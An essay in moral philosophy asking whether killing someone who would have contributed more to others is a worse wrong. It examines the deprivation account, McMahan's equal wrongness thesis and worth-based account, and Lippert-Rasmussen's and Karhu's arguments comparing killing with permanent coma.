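# Is it worse to kill someone who would have contributed more? Lost futures and the wrongness of killing

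## What a killing takes away, and from whom

The ethics of killing is the study of why it is wrong to kill people, when killing might be permissible, and whether some killings are worse than others. Almost everyone agrees that killing an innocent person is gravely wrong, but philosophers agree much less about why. Fred Feldman called the lack of a good explanation "one of the most notorious scandals of moral philosophy", as Rainer Ebert (2016) notes in *The Wrongness of Killing*. Part of the difficulty is that the victim loses a future, and other people lose whatever the victim would have done for them. Both losses vary greatly between victims, and it is not obvious whether the wrongness of the killing varies with them.

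Suppose someone kills either a researcher or a recluse, each of whom had 40 good years ahead. The researcher's work would also have given other people 1,000 extra years of life in total, which nobody else would have supplied, while the recluse's work would have given them nothing. Nobody could know these numbers about a real person, but stipulating them lets us hold the victim's own loss fixed while changing the loss to others.

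### Three losses

The victim loses the good life they would have had, valued from their own point of view. Here that is 40 years in either case. Family and friends lose a particular person, whom no one else can replace. Everyone else loses the victim's contributions, which are the benefits that the victim's future work, care or taxes would have brought, minus whatever others would have supplied in the victim's place. The loss of care is partly a personal loss and partly a lost contribution, because a neighbour can cook for a dead man's children but cannot replace him as their father.

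The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin makes a similar comparison in *Life's Dominion* (1993), a book about abortion and euthanasia. He asks whether the death of a parent of young children, a brilliant employer of large numbers of people, or a musical genius is a worse waste of life than the death, at the same age, of someone who found life just as satisfying but was less valuable to others. The recluse fits this last description. A recluse would normally leave fewer mourners than a researcher, so suppose also that the two deaths cause equal grief. On a plain count of years, the researcher's death then takes away 1,040 and the recluse's 40, a ratio of 26 to 1, and lost contributions account for the entire difference.

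The victim's loss and the lost contributions can overlap, because doing something for others may be part of what makes one's own life go well. In *The Ethics of Killing*, Jeff McMahan (2002) counts achievement as one good among many, alongside pleasure, personal relations and knowledge. He thinks Mozart's life would have been even better with ten more symphonies as good as the 40th, although each addition would eventually count for less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes a version of Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. People on the machine believe that they are winning Nobel prizes and spending time with friends, and they get all the pleasure of it, but none of it happens. Refusing the machine does not seem irrational. If it isn't, real achievement matters to a life apart from how it feels.

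A killer who stops the researcher's work may therefore take an achievement from the researcher as well as years from the patients. These losses fall on different people, so counting both is not double counting. But the two victims' 40 good years must then be equally good with everything included, so the recluse's years must contain enough other goods, such as friendship by letter or music, to match the researcher's. Otherwise the victims' own losses would differ too, and a judgement that one killing was worse could be explained either by what the victim lost or by what others lost.

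### How death can be bad for the person who dies

Epicurus denied that the victim loses anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his argument, only experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves, and anything else is good or bad only through the experiences it causes. Being dead is not an experience and causes none. So being dead is neither good nor bad for the dead person. (The argument leaves room for a painful process of dying to be bad.)

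Thomas Nagel's reply, from 1970, was that something can be bad for people by keeping good things from them. A sedative that makes someone sleep through a joyous occasion is bad for that person even if it never causes a moment's pain. Philosophers call the resulting view the deprivation account: death is bad for someone to the extent that it takes away good life that the person would otherwise have had. John Broome's version, which McMahan, in *Death, Killing, and War*, quotes, comes down to a subtraction:

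badness of the death for the victim = goodness of the longer life the victim would have led − goodness of the life the victim actually led

The longer life is counterfactual, meaning the life the victim would have had without the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have prospered for 25 years and then suffered for five. The good years outweigh the bad ones, so her death is bad for her. If she would instead have had 25 bad years and then five tolerable ones, the same death would be good for her. The researcher and the recluse each lose the same amount, 40 good years. The account doesn't count the patients' losses because it measures only what the victim loses.

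Most philosophers who reply to Epicurus accept some form of the deprivation account. Daniel Rubio (2021), in *Death's Shadow Lightened*, objects that it makes death an opportunity cost, different only in size from missing a concert. He compares an epidemic that kills everyone in a remote village, leaving nobody to miss them, with a hack that closes a dating website for a day, so that many people miss out on a happy relationship and never find another. Even if the total deprivation is equal, the epidemic seems much worse, and anyone who could prevent only one would prevent the epidemic. Rubio concludes that the deprivation account cannot explain why people treat death as so special a harm. A defender could accept the intuition and reply that deprivation is only part of what makes death bad.

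If only the amount of lost life counted, the worst time to die would also be immediately after conception, which hardly anyone believes. McMahan discounts the loss when the individual has few psychological links to the future self who would have enjoyed the good life. Dworkin instead holds that a death is more tragic the more it frustrates the investment that the person and others have already made in the life. McMahan's discount does not distinguish the researcher from the recluse, since both are adults, but Dworkin's measure might if the researcher has spent twenty years on work that is still unfinished.

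### Bad deaths and wrong killings

A death can be very bad without anyone having done wrong, as when an avalanche buries a skier. The badness of a death is how much worse things are because the person died, either for the victim or for everyone together. The wrongness of a killing is the strength of the moral objection to the act. Wrongness in this sense comes in degrees, although people often use "wrong" for the all-or-nothing verdict that an act is impermissible. *The Ethics of Killing* separates that verdict from the strength of the reasons behind it. In *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, Todd Karhu gives a test for comparing acts. One act is more wrong than another if the objection to it would be harder for other moral considerations to outweigh. If saving a hundred people could justify killing the recluse as a side effect, but could not justify killing the researcher in the same way,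 then killing the researcher is more wrong.

Dworkin believes that most people judge deaths and killings by different standards. They may think it worse when a father of young children dies than when a bachelor does, but still think it no less wicked to kill the bachelor. Most people think, Dworkin writes, that "the murder of a depressive handicapped octogenarian misanthrope is as heinous" as that of someone younger, healthier or "more valuable to others", and that courts must punish it as seriously. The phrase "more valuable to others" applies directly to the researcher. Dworkin describes this as both common opinion and the law's position, and adds that any other view would seem monstrous. This shows how firmly people hold the belief, but not whether they are right to hold it.

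One reason to think they are right depends on distinguishing two meanings of "the value of a life". The phrase can mean how good the life is for the person living it, which plainly varies. It can also mean the person's moral standing, which McMahan calls the person's worth and which need not vary. Someone can have a miserable life and matter as much as anyone else. A life's usefulness to other people is separate from both. *The Ethics of Killing* treats worth as independent of what the person's future would contain, whether that would be good for the person, good for others or good impersonally.

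Even arguments for the importance of each individual can easily confuse a life's value to particular people with its value overall. The Austrian philosopher Joseph Popper-Lynkeus held that the death of any person, except murderers and suicides, matters more than all the scientific, artistic and technological advances ever made. He said that anyone who doubted this should imagine the death to be their own or that of the person they loved most. Dworkin replies that this shows only how much a life matters to the person living it and to those who love them. A person's own life may be worth more to them than all of science, but it would be ludicrous to call their death a worse event than the destruction of all human art and knowledge. Likewise, the great value of the researcher's work to strangers does not by itself show that the researcher has a higher standing than the recluse.

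### Three questions that need separate answers

Is the researcher's death a worse event than the recluse's? Is killing the researcher a worse wrong? Should the difference affect whom people save or how courts punish?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not commit anyone to answering yes to the next. For instance, if a police officer who can stop only one of two murders ought to stop a particular one, that murder need not be the more wrong. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan imagines someone who can prevent either a terrorist's bomb from killing fifty people or an accidental gas explosion from killing fifty others and slightly injuring a few more. He argues that it is reasonable to prevent the explosion, although only the bombing is a wrong. The choice of what to prevent depends on the consequences, so the officer might have good reason to save the researcher even if the two murders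 would be equally wrong. Scarce medical treatment raises a further problem of fairness. Dworkin calls it a different and harder question than murder, and observes that many doctors give some weight to a patient's value to others.

The distinction between killing and failing to save matters here, but choosing whom to kill can be much like choosing whom to save. McMahan describes a runaway trolley that will kill hundreds of people unless a bystander diverts it onto one of two side tracks, with a twenty-year-old on one and a ninety-year-old on the other. Most people think the bystander may divert the trolley. Once it is permissible to kill either person, the young person's greater loss counts in choosing between them. If the two people were instead the researcher and the recluse, any case for sparing the researcher would have to rest on lost contributions alone, since both would lose the same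 by dying.

The killer's knowledge also matters. A robber who shoots a stranger may unknowingly destroy 1,000 years of benefits to others. Or suppose that the researcher's project had a one in ten chance of producing the 1,000 years and would otherwise have produced nothing. The expected loss of contributions is then 100 years, even if the project would in fact have succeeded. How bad the death is depends on the actual loss, but the objection to the act more plausibly depends on the loss that the killer expected or could have foreseen. An account based on loss can explain why a failed attempt at murder is wrong only in this second way. To avoid this complication, suppose that the killer knows all the numbers.

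### Two answers in outline

Consequentialists judge acts by their results. In the classic form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, an act is right only if it produces a greater total of good minus bad, for everyone, than any alternative. If we count each good year equally and ignore side effects, it would be right to kill the recluse when that is the only way to save two people with 40 years each, because 80 is more than 40. Killing the researcher would have to save at least 27 such people, because saving 26 would only equal the 1,040 years lost. On this view the researcher's death is the worse event, killing the researcher is much harder to justify, and a rescuer should save the researcher first. A consequentialist could still favour equal sentences for the two murders if a graded scale would work badly in practice. Many people find the theory intolerable because the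 same arithmetic would let a surgeon kill a healthy patient in secret and use the organs to save five others. Some consequentialists accept that result. Others revise the theory, for example by counting a killing as a worse outcome than an ordinary death. Even then, the surgeon's act seems to be right if the five patients are dying because someone tried to murder them, since one killing would prevent five.

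On a rights-based view, a killing primarily wrongs the person killed. Daniel Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, explains that consequentialists think one may always promote the good, while their opponents deny this when it means killing one person to save five. Each person has a right not to be killed, which they can forfeit by attacking someone or waive by consenting, but their talents do not make it stronger or weaker. In McMahan's account, the killer fails to respect the worth of a person, and persons have equal worth, so the recluse has the same complaint as the researcher. Philosophers call the general claim the equal wrongness thesis. On its main rival, the harm-based account, wrongness depends on how much the victim loses, but the researcher and the recluse lose the same, so this account does not rank their killings either. Both positions compare killings with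 other things equal, and as Karhu points out, the equal wrongness thesis sets aside a killing's effects on third parties. Someone could therefore accept the thesis and still hold that the researcher's killer does something harder to justify, because strangers lose 1,000 years as well. To deny this, a defender of rights has to explain why their loss adds nothing to the objection, perhaps because the strangers never had a claim on the researcher's work.

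## Two soldiers in a village: does a greater loss to the victim make a killing worse?

It helps to know whether a victim's own loss makes a killing worse before asking whether the strangers' loss makes it worse to kill the researcher. The researcher and the recluse both lose 40 years, so comparing them can't answer the first question. McMahan (1995), in *Killing and Equality*, compares victims who lose very different amounts. He imagines Lieutenant Calley and Charlie Company, the American soldiers who massacred Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968, entering a village. One soldier wantonly shoots Young, who is 20, and another wantonly shoots Old, who is 90 and had at most a few weeks or months to live.

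On the harm-based account, killing Young is far more wrong than killing Old. Suppose Young would have lived to 80 and Old for another two months. Young then loses 720 months and Old loses two, a ratio of 360 to 1. The gap is even wider if Old's last months would have been poor. Yet McMahan, like Dworkin, thinks most people and the law treat the two murders as equally wrong.

He adds two more pairs. Bright is more intelligent and imaginative than Dull, forms deeper relationships, and is cheerful where Dull is depressive. These differences are mostly genetic, so Dull cannot do much about them. Rich and Poor differ only in their circumstances, but suppose that money would make Rich's future much better than Poor's. On the harm-based account, it is worse to kill Bright than Dull, and worse to kill Rich than Poor. These verdicts are arguably harder to accept than the one about age. Dull is already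 worse off because of depression, and Poor because of poverty, yet the account implies that murdering them is a lesser wrong.

McMahan is reporting his own reaction and what he takes to be the common one. In *Valuing different human lives* (2014), Geoffrey Goodwin and Justin Landy studied how ordinary people think about victims of different ages. Age strongly affected whom participants would save and whose death they found more tragic. Participants saw people as more equal in their rights against being harmed or killed than in their claims to be saved, but they did not see even the rights against being killed as completely equal. So most people seem to separate the badness of a death from the wrongness of a killing, though perhaps less sharply than McMahan does.

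### The case for measuring the loss

The harm-based account is plausible because killing does about the worst thing to a victim that anyone can do, and it would be odd if that were not why killing is wrong. The account also explains why it is less wrong to kill a dog than a person. A dog's future contains fewer and poorer goods, and the dog is only weakly connected to it psychologically. Death can also make a person's years of work towards a goal pointless, which does not happen to a dog. The same reasoning explains why killing a dog is normally worse than killing a frog.

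McMahan himself once relied on the account. In *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, a conference paper written in June 1992, he assumed that in most cases the wrongness of a killing varies with how bad the death is for the victim. He allowed exceptions where the victim is guilty or liable to attack, and accepted that other factors matter too, such as whether the killer intends the death or only foresees it. The two soldiers don't differ in any of these respects, so the village is a hard case for the account.

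The best-known argument that killing is wrong because of what the victim loses comes from Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*. He assumes that killing adults like us is wrong and asks why. His answer is that the victim loses all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up the rest of their life, including things they would only later have come to value. He rejects two other explanations. One is that killing brutalises the killer, but he argues that it does so only if the act is already hideous. The other is the loss to friends and relatives, which would not explain why it is wrong to kill hermits, or people whose friends easily make new friends. He argues that the victim's loss explains why killing is among the worst crimes. His account also fits the attitude of people with terminal illnesses, who think that dying early is bad for them because of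 the future they will miss. Marquis then argues that a fetus has such a future too, and most of the debate about his paper concerns that step.

The recluse is the kind of victim Marquis has in mind when he mentions hermits. Killing the recluse is gravely wrong even though nobody else loses any contributions, so lost contributions cannot be the basic reason why killing is wrong. They could still make some killings worse. Similarly, stealing from a millionaire who never notices is wrong, so hardship is not the basic reason why theft is wrong, but a theft that leaves a family hungry may well be worse.

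Marquis claims only that having a valuable future is enough to create a strong presumption against killing someone. He does not rank killings by the years lost, and he allows that it may be wrong for other reasons to kill nursing-home residents who lack such a future. But if the loss explains the wrong, we would expect a greater loss to make a killing worse. This is a problem for his account, because killing Old would then be less wrong than killing Young. Carson Strong made a similar objection about terminally ill patients, whom it is wrong to kill even though they have no future like ours. Di Nucci (2016), in *Analysing the Wrongness of Killing*, would count a terminally ill patient's short future as valuable too. In *Broadening the future of value account of the wrongness of killing*, he objects that Marquis's narrower reading violates basic principles of equality. Di Nucci's broader reading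 does make it wrong to kill Old, but the two killings are equally wrong only if all valuable futures count equally, however short. In that case, the size of the loss no longer explains how wrong a killing is.

### Could the intuition be a mistake?

A defender of the harm-based account can answer that people are wrong about the village case and try to explain their mistake. McMahan considers three explanations.

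People may judge the two killings equally wrong because the soldiers are equally vicious, confusing the soldiers with their acts. If one thief steals an object worth $1,000, and another steals something he believes is worth $1,000 but is really worth a dollar, their characters are equally bad, but the second thief's act is less wrong. McMahan replies that he still finds the two killings equally wrong after warning himself about this confusion. He also changes the story so that Young's killer enjoys it, while Old's killer acts with deep reluctance and only to escape his comrades' ridicule. If people were judging the act by the agent, killing Old should now look less wrong, both because Old loses less and because his killer is less vicious, but McMahan still finds the acts equally wrong. This is a good test, although he reports only his own reaction.

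Perhaps, instead, both crimes are so terrible that we fail to notice the difference between them. In the 1970s, some commentators on the Khmer Rouge's killings in Cambodia said that our assessment should be the same whether the regime had killed 100,000 people or two million. McMahan replies that this explanation works only if killing Old is a terrible crime, and on the harm-based account it isn't, since Old loses only weeks or months. Also, if loss is what matters, the difference should be easy to see, because Young's loss is hundreds of times greater.

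This reply succeeds against the view that only the victim's loss matters, but it is weaker against a mixed view, on which every murder involves a large fixed wrong and the victim's loss adds to it. Suppose, for illustration, that every murder has 10,000 units of wrongness plus one for each month of life lost. Killing Young then scores 10,720 and killing Old 10,002, a difference of about 7 percent, which people could easily overlook. The mixed view also fits Goodwin and Landy's finding that people see rights against killing as nearly but not completely equal. McMahan rejects the mixed view because the two killings seem exactly equal to him, but it is doubtful that anyone's intuitions are that precise.

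The remaining explanation starts from the competing intuition that, if you could stop only one of the soldiers, you should presumably save Young. If you should prevent the more serious of two wrongs, killing Young must be the more serious wrong. McMahan rejects that premise about prevention. He argues that what to prevent depends mainly on the consequences, as in his example of the bomb and the gas explosion, and that our concern about wrongdoing in itself should mainly be a concern not to do wrong ourselves. On this view, you should save Young because Young has more to lose, which leaves open which murder is worse. The same goes for a rescuer who prefers the person who will do more for others, as in William Godwin's case of the burning palace. McMahan's argument does not show that the murders are equally wrong, but it does mean that we cannot show they are unequal just by asking which one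 to prevent.

### What a person is worth

If the intuition is right, something other than the victim's loss must explain it. One could try to keep the harm-based account by claiming that all deaths are equally bad. The theologian Paul Ramsey apparently thought so, writing that "death is not more a tragedy at one time than another". McMahan answers that even if all our days are equally valuable, more days can still be better than fewer.

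He suspects that the claim appeals to people because they confuse the value of a life with the worth of the person. If the badness of a death depended on the person's worth, death could never be good for anyone, even someone with nothing but agony ahead, because every person has positive worth. So the badness of a death must depend on what the person's future would contain. But the wrongness of a killing could still depend on the person's worth, a view McMahan calls the worth-based account. Neither age nor money changes a person's worth, so the account implies that killing Old is as wrong as killing Young, and killing Poor as wrong as killing Rich. It can also explain why killing two people is worse than killing one, since the killer violates the worth of two persons.

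Immanuel Kant drew a similar distinction in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He held that anything an equivalent can replace has a price, whereas persons have dignity, meaning that they are above all price and have no equivalent. *Conscientious objection to intentional killing* points out that ideas like this underlie freedom and equality in liberal democracies, even among people who do not accept the rest of Kant's philosophy. Kant says that skill and diligence in work have a market price, and that wit and lively imagination have a "fancy price", meaning that they appeal to our taste. The researcher's skill would then have a very high price, and an equally good team could in principle replace it. But nothing could replace either the researcher or the recluse as a person.

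The claim that a person has no equivalent does not immediately show that the two killings are equally wrong. Strictly speaking, another person is not an equivalent either, so perhaps we cannot compare the two killings at all. McMahan starts from judgements about particular cases, such as the village, rather than trying to derive equality from the concept of dignity. He concludes from these judgements that Kant's tradition was right to require respect for persons.

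### Two thresholds

The worth-based account needs an explanation of why persons have more worth than animals. McMahan answers that persons have higher cognitive and emotional capacities, such as rationality, autonomy, imagination and the ability to form deep relationships. This creates two problems. First, if wrongness depended on worth alone, it would be no worse to kill a healthy young dog than a decrepit old one, but it does seem worse. Second, Bright has higher capacities than Dull, so if worth rises with capacity, killing Bright is more wrong after all.

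McMahan deals with the dogs by adding a *threshold of respect*. If a victim's capacities fall below it, the wrongness of the killing depends on how much the victim loses. If they are above it, the killing is wrong because it fails to respect the victim's worth. He deals with Bright and Dull by adding a *threshold of equal worth*, beyond which higher capacities bring no additional worth. He supposes that the two thresholds fall at the same level of capacity, and he calls everyone above that level a person. The result is the two-tiered account, which resembles a position Robert Nozick labelled "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people".

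| Account | Young and Old | Bright and Dull | Young dog and old dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-based | Killing Young is worse | Killing Bright is worse | Killing the young dog is worse |
| Worth-based, without thresholds | Equally wrong | Killing Bright is worse | Equally wrong |
| Two-tiered | Equally wrong | Equally wrong | Killing the young dog is worse |

Only the two-tiered account matches McMahan's intuitions about all three pairs, but he designed it to match them. Karhu makes the same point about McMahan's account of worth, whose main attraction is that it implies the equal wrongness thesis. If we need to know whether the thesis is true to choose between theories of killing, we cannot then use the theory we chose as evidence for the thesis. McMahan admits that he is uncertain what the basis of respect is, and that his appeal to capacities does little to explain the intuition.

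### When the size of the loss stops mattering

If respect simply added to the importance of harm in the two-tiered account, killing Young would be more wrong than killing Old, because it would involve the same failure of respect and a much greater harm. McMahan therefore holds that respect replaces harm altogether in the village case, though it clearly does not do so in every case.

Suppose that one soldier inflicts ten minutes of moderately severe pain on a villager, and another inflicts an hour of extreme agony on a different villager, with no lasting damage to either. Both soldiers fail to respect their victims, but the second soldier's act is plainly worse. In a later introduction to the subject, McMahan gives more everyday examples: it is worse to break both of someone's arms than to break their little finger, and worse to steal $5,000 than $5. So the size of the harm stops mattering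 only when the act helps to bring about the victim's death. McMahan calls this the lethality condition, and it covers some cases of letting die as well as killing. A soldier who wantonly let Old die, when he could easily have saved him, would do as much wrong as one who wantonly let Young die.

The harm to the victim sometimes matters even among killings. In McMahan's 1995 version of the runaway trolley case, the trolley is a train, and Young and Old are on the two side tracks. Old's smaller loss again seems to be a reason to send the train towards him. McMahan suggests that this case differs from the village because here it is permissible to kill one of them. So the harm stops mattering only if the killing is wrong all things considered, which he calls the wrongness condition, and the victim is above the threshold of respect. McMahan acknowledges in *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008)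 that many liberals disagree about the train and think the bystander should give Young and Old equal chances, ideally by flipping a coin.

The wrongness condition looks circular. If the bystander ought to kill Old, then killing Young would be wrong, so the size of Young's loss should not matter. But killing Young would be wrong only because Young would lose more. McMahan's solution is to split the decision into stages. The bystander first asks whether it would be permissible to kill each soldier if the other were not there. The bystander compares their losses only after finding that the answer is yes in both cases. This avoids the circularity as long as the first-stage answers do not depend on how much each person would lose.

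Equality can matter as well as harm when choosing where to send the train. Suppose Rich and Poor are on the two tracks. Poor would lose less by dying because his future would be less good, which favours sending the train towards him. But he has already had a worse life through no fault of his own, so a concern for equality favours sending it towards Rich. In the village, neither equality nor the size of the victim's loss affects how wrong the murders are. McMahan says he cannot explain why only respect matters in such cases. He speculates that destroying a person against their will violates respect so severely that nothing else affects how wrong it is.

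### Why would worth stop rising?

The capacities that distinguish persons from animals also vary among persons, so it seems arbitrary that they should affect an individual's worth only up to a threshold. Children's capacities grow gradually, but on the two-tiered account their status jumps from deserving no respect to deserving as much as anyone. Replacing the sharp threshold with a vague range lasting several months would make the change less sudden but no smaller. McMahan could shrink the jump by letting worth keep rising above the threshold, but then killing Bright would be worse than killing Dull, a conclusion he calls shockingly elitist. He left this dilemma unresolved in 1995.

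Thirteen years later McMahan was, if anything, less confident. Tim Mulgan had objected that McMahan's view was an unstable combination of properties that come in degrees and Kantian intuitions that need sharp boundaries. McMahan agreed that this was obviously right and listed seven challenges to the equal wrongness thesis that he considered powerful. One is that a threshold low enough to include very young children should also include chimpanzees, while one that excludes all animals would exclude young children too. Another is that the size of the victim's loss affects how wrong it is to injure someone, so it seems arbitrary that it should not affect how wrong it is to kill someone. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen sharpened this challenge by comparing killing with making someone unconscious, and Karhu later developed the argument using permanent coma.

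Another challenge to the thesis is that killing someone who will certainly die within a minute or an hour, in order to save another innocent person, seems less wrong than killing someone with decades ahead for the same purpose. A defender could say that the first killing is not wrong at all, and that the thesis applies only to wrongful killings. But then the amount of life lost helps determine whether a killing is wrong, which makes it even more puzzling that this loss does not affect how wrong a wrongful killing is. This reply also conflicts with McMahan's staged answer about the train, which requires that permissibility not depend on the victim's loss. The law is stricter than intuition here. McMahan notes that killing a permanently unconscious patient for an organ is murder, even if the patient would have died within a day or two and the organ is the recipient's only hope.

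McMahan proposes a three-tiered account to reduce the jump in status. He places an intermediate group, which includes very young children and some of the higher animals, between simple animals and full persons. The more developed the capacities of someone in this group, the harder it is to justify sacrificing them for others. A child's worth therefore rises in small steps until it equals that of a full person, but it still stops rising at that point. The account also raises an awkward question about whether we may sacrifice someone barely inside the top tier to save a large number of individuals barely outside it. If being in the top tier matters morally, the answer should be no, yet the difference in their capacities is tiny.

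John Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* how a status without degrees could rest on a property with degrees. All the points inside a circle are equally inside it, although some are nearer the centre. This shows that equal worth above a threshold is coherent, but it does not explain why being inside the circle should matter morally when the distance from the centre does not. Adults of all ages get one vote each, but the voting age is a convention we adopt because it is practical. McMahan considers a similar defence of equality, on which it is best to treat people as equals even though they are not, and finds it almost unthinkable to accept that equality is nothing more than this.

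Other philosophers avoid the threshold by basing equality on something else. Rahul Kumar bases it on the kind of life characteristic of the human species, which includes governing oneself by reason. The same principles would then cover every human being, including those with severe cognitive impairments. McMahan asks why the nature of other members of a species should determine how we treat an individual who lacks that nature. Kumar might instead mean that every human being has an inner tendency to develop rationality, but McMahan replies that someone without the necessary genes would have no such tendency.

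John Harris, in *Why Kill the Cabin Boy?*, restates a principle from his book *The Value of Life* that does not mention capacities. All of us who want to go on living have "the rest of our lives" ahead of us, and none of us knows how long that is. Harris argues that whether we are 17 or 70, we suffer the same injustice if someone deliberately cuts it short. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* replies that if people can place no value on their lives, they can presumably also value them to different degrees and at different ages. Di Nucci raises a problem for any view based only on what the victim wants. Interrupting a speaker also frustrates someone's wishes, so frustration alone cannot explain what is special about killing. He thinks the loss of a future explains this better. But if the loss is part of the explanation, we again have to ask whether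 a greater loss makes a killing worse.

Rejecting the equal wrongness thesis would raise problems of its own. If the factors that matter in choosing whom to save also matter in judging murders, it might be worse to kill good people than bad ones. McMahan asked his students whether one ought to save a virtuous person or an unrepentant murderer of the same age who had already been punished and was no longer dangerous. All of them chose the virtuous person. He finds the resulting view of murder less repellent than one that ranks victims by their capacities, but still offensive to egalitarian commitments, and he warns that people would abuse it if it were widely accepted. He ends by saying that those commitments seem to rest on "distressingly insecure foundations". The judgement that killing Old is about as wrong as killing Young is more secure than any of the theories offered to explain it.

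### What the equal wrongness thesis leaves open

As McMahan states the thesis, the wrongness of killing a person does not depend on how much the person would lose, or on whether the person is clever, likeable or virtuous. It can depend on facts that make the person liable to be killed or deserving of it, such as an unjust attack on someone else. The thesis is about causing death, so if a killer also tortures the victim, the torture is a separate wrong. Karhu explains that the thesis also leaves aside whether the victim consented, whether the killer intended the death or merely foresaw it, and whether the killer and victim were close friends.

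The researcher's intelligence and training are facts about the victim, so they do not make killing the researcher more wrong than killing the recluse. The thesis does not cover the 1,000 years that other people lose, or any other effect on third parties. But in 1992 McMahan listed such side effects among the factors that may contribute to the wrongness of a killing, and in 1995 he counted them as part of the case against infanticide.

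The years that strangers lose could add to the objection to a killing even if Young's 60 lost years do not. On McMahan's account, Young's loss adds nothing because respect for Young already covers the wrong done to Young, but it does not cover what happens to anyone else. Shooting an airline pilot in mid-flight, so that the passengers die too, is clearly worse than shooting the same pilot at home, even though the pilot has the same worth and loses the same future. The passengers, however, had a right not to be killed, while the researcher's patients may have had no right to the researcher's help. Whether the patients' loss counts without such a right depends on what a killer owes to people other than the victim, and the case of the two soldiers does not settle that.

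## Killing and permanent coma: an argument that killings differ in wrongness

The judgement that killing Old is about as wrong as killing Young comes from comparing one murder with another. It is harder to defend when we compare murders with comas. Putting a stranger into a permanent coma takes away all their future experience, much as killing them does, and it seems worse to inflict a coma that takes away fifty years of experience than one that takes away a single year. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen used this comparison to argue against the equal wrongness thesis in 2007, and Karhu reworked the argument in 2019. If either argument succeeds, the size of a loss can affect how wrong a murder is, which removes one reason for expecting lost contributions to be irrelevant.

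### Three claims that cannot all be true

In Karhu's report, Lippert-Rasmussen considers three claims, each of which looks plausible alone:

1. All killings of persons are equally wrong.
2. Making a person unconscious for a longer period is more wrong than doing so for a shorter one, other things being the same.
3. Depriving a person of a certain amount of conscious experience by killing them is exactly as wrong as depriving them of the same amount by making them unconscious, other things being the same.

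Suppose that one murderer kills a woman with fifty years left to live, and another kills a man with one year left. The first claim implies that the murders are equally wrong. Now suppose that each attacker instead gives the victim a drug that causes a total coma until the victim dies naturally. The second claim implies that drugging the woman is more wrong, because her coma lasts fifty years and the man's lasts one. But the third claim implies that each drugging is as wrong as the matching murder, so killing the woman must be more wrong too. That contradicts the first claim, which is the one Lippert-Rasmussen gives up.

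Lippert-Rasmussen had already defended the equivalence of killing and causing unconsciousness in *Two Puzzles for Deontologists* (2001), where he combined it with the observation that a killing can prolong the victim's life. To kill someone is to cause their death, and the victim might otherwise have died even sooner. For example, a rescuer might drag a man out of a burning house and onto a frozen lake, where the ice gives way and he drowns an hour after the fire would have killed him. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that some killings of innocent people are not wrong in any respect, so there is no objection to them that needs to be outweighed.

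Karhu agrees that the equal wrongness thesis is false but thinks the argument from the three claims fails. He mainly doubts the third claim, because people usually wake from a coma that someone inflicts in the middle of their lives but never from death, and taking away a person's last period of consciousness may be a special wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen could restrict the claim to comas that last until death. But the second claim would then also have to compare only permanent comas, which makes it less obvious. Perhaps it seemed compelling because we were imagining victims who wake up. Someone who thinks killing a person with one year left to live is as wrong as killing a person with fifty may think the same about putting them in permanent comas.

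Lippert-Rasmussen could also keep the third claim unrestricted and deny that the last period is special. He notes that the end of a life need not be more valuable than any other part. Karhu objects that making sure someone never experiences anything again might be an especially serious offence, however good the lost period would have been.

### From a murder to a month's coma

Karhu's own argument has two premises, both of which apply when other things are equal. The first is that killing someone is exactly as wrong as making them unconscious until their death, if they lose the same amount of conscious life. The second is that making someone unconscious for a period at the end of life is exactly as wrong as doing so for an equal period in the middle.

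The first premise implies that killing someone with a month to live is as wrong as putting her into a coma for that month. The second implies that inducing this coma is as wrong as putting someone into a month-long coma in the middle of life. The equal wrongness thesis implies that killing someone with a month to live is also as wrong as killing someone with fifty good years ahead. It follows that killing someone with fifty good years ahead is no worse than putting someone into a coma for a month.

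Karhu calls this result absurd. Suppose the only way to save two strangers were to put a man into a coma for a month, after which he would wake unharmed. Many people would think that permissible. If killing him were no harder to justify, it would also be permissible to kill him to save them.

This argument improves on Lippert-Rasmussen's because it doesn't assume that longer permanent comas are worse than shorter ones. It needs only the judgement that causing a permanent coma that lasts a month is less wrong than murdering someone in the middle of life, which defenders of equal wrongness presumably share. They therefore have to reject one of the premises.

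### Is killing worse than a coma that lasts until death?

If killing is worse than causing a permanent coma, it must have some feature that makes it worse. Karhu argues that killing has no such feature on either of the two main definitions of death, which are ceasing to exist and the end of vital bodily processes.

Matthew Hanser uses the first definition in a 2013 essay. He writes that someone who has been killed "does not continue on at all", while an unconscious person continues in an impaired state. Frances Kamm similarly thinks that determining another person's nonexistence against their will is part of what makes killing wrong. She expects people would treat someone less harshly for causing a permanent coma than for killing.

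Karhu answers with two versions of a case in which a driver is rushing to hospital for life-saving treatment when a pedestrian steps into the road. In the first, the driver runs the pedestrian over. In the second, the driver presses a button that makes the pedestrian divide, like an amoeba, into two people, who land on either side of the road so that the car passes between them. One person can't be identical with two, so arguably the pedestrian no longer exists. But pressing the button is much less objectionable than running the pedestrian over, so ending someone's existence cannot by itself be what makes killing so wrong.

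A critic might say that division is less bad because it preserves what matters in survival, since two people carry on the pedestrian's memories and plans. Karhu replies that anyone who says this accepts that the wrongness of an act depends on how bad it is for the victim, and so has rejected equal wrongness. This doesn't quite follow. A defender of equal wrongness could say that an act must take something important from the victim to be a grave wrong, but that how much it takes doesn't affect how wrong it is.

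To support the premise without relying on division, Karhu considers people who cease to exist in the ordinary way, by losing something essential to them. Many philosophers think the essential thing is either a person's psychology or the parts of the brain that can support consciousness. On these views, a person in a permanent vegetative state no longer exists, because damage to the cortex and limbic system has destroyed the capacity for consciousness. Damage to the reticular activating system, a brainstem network that keeps us awake, leaves that capacity and most of the stored psychology intact, although the patient will never wake. Withdrawing life support would therefore end the existence of the brainstem patient but not of the vegetative one. It is very hard to believe that this difference makes withdrawal worse in the brainstem case.

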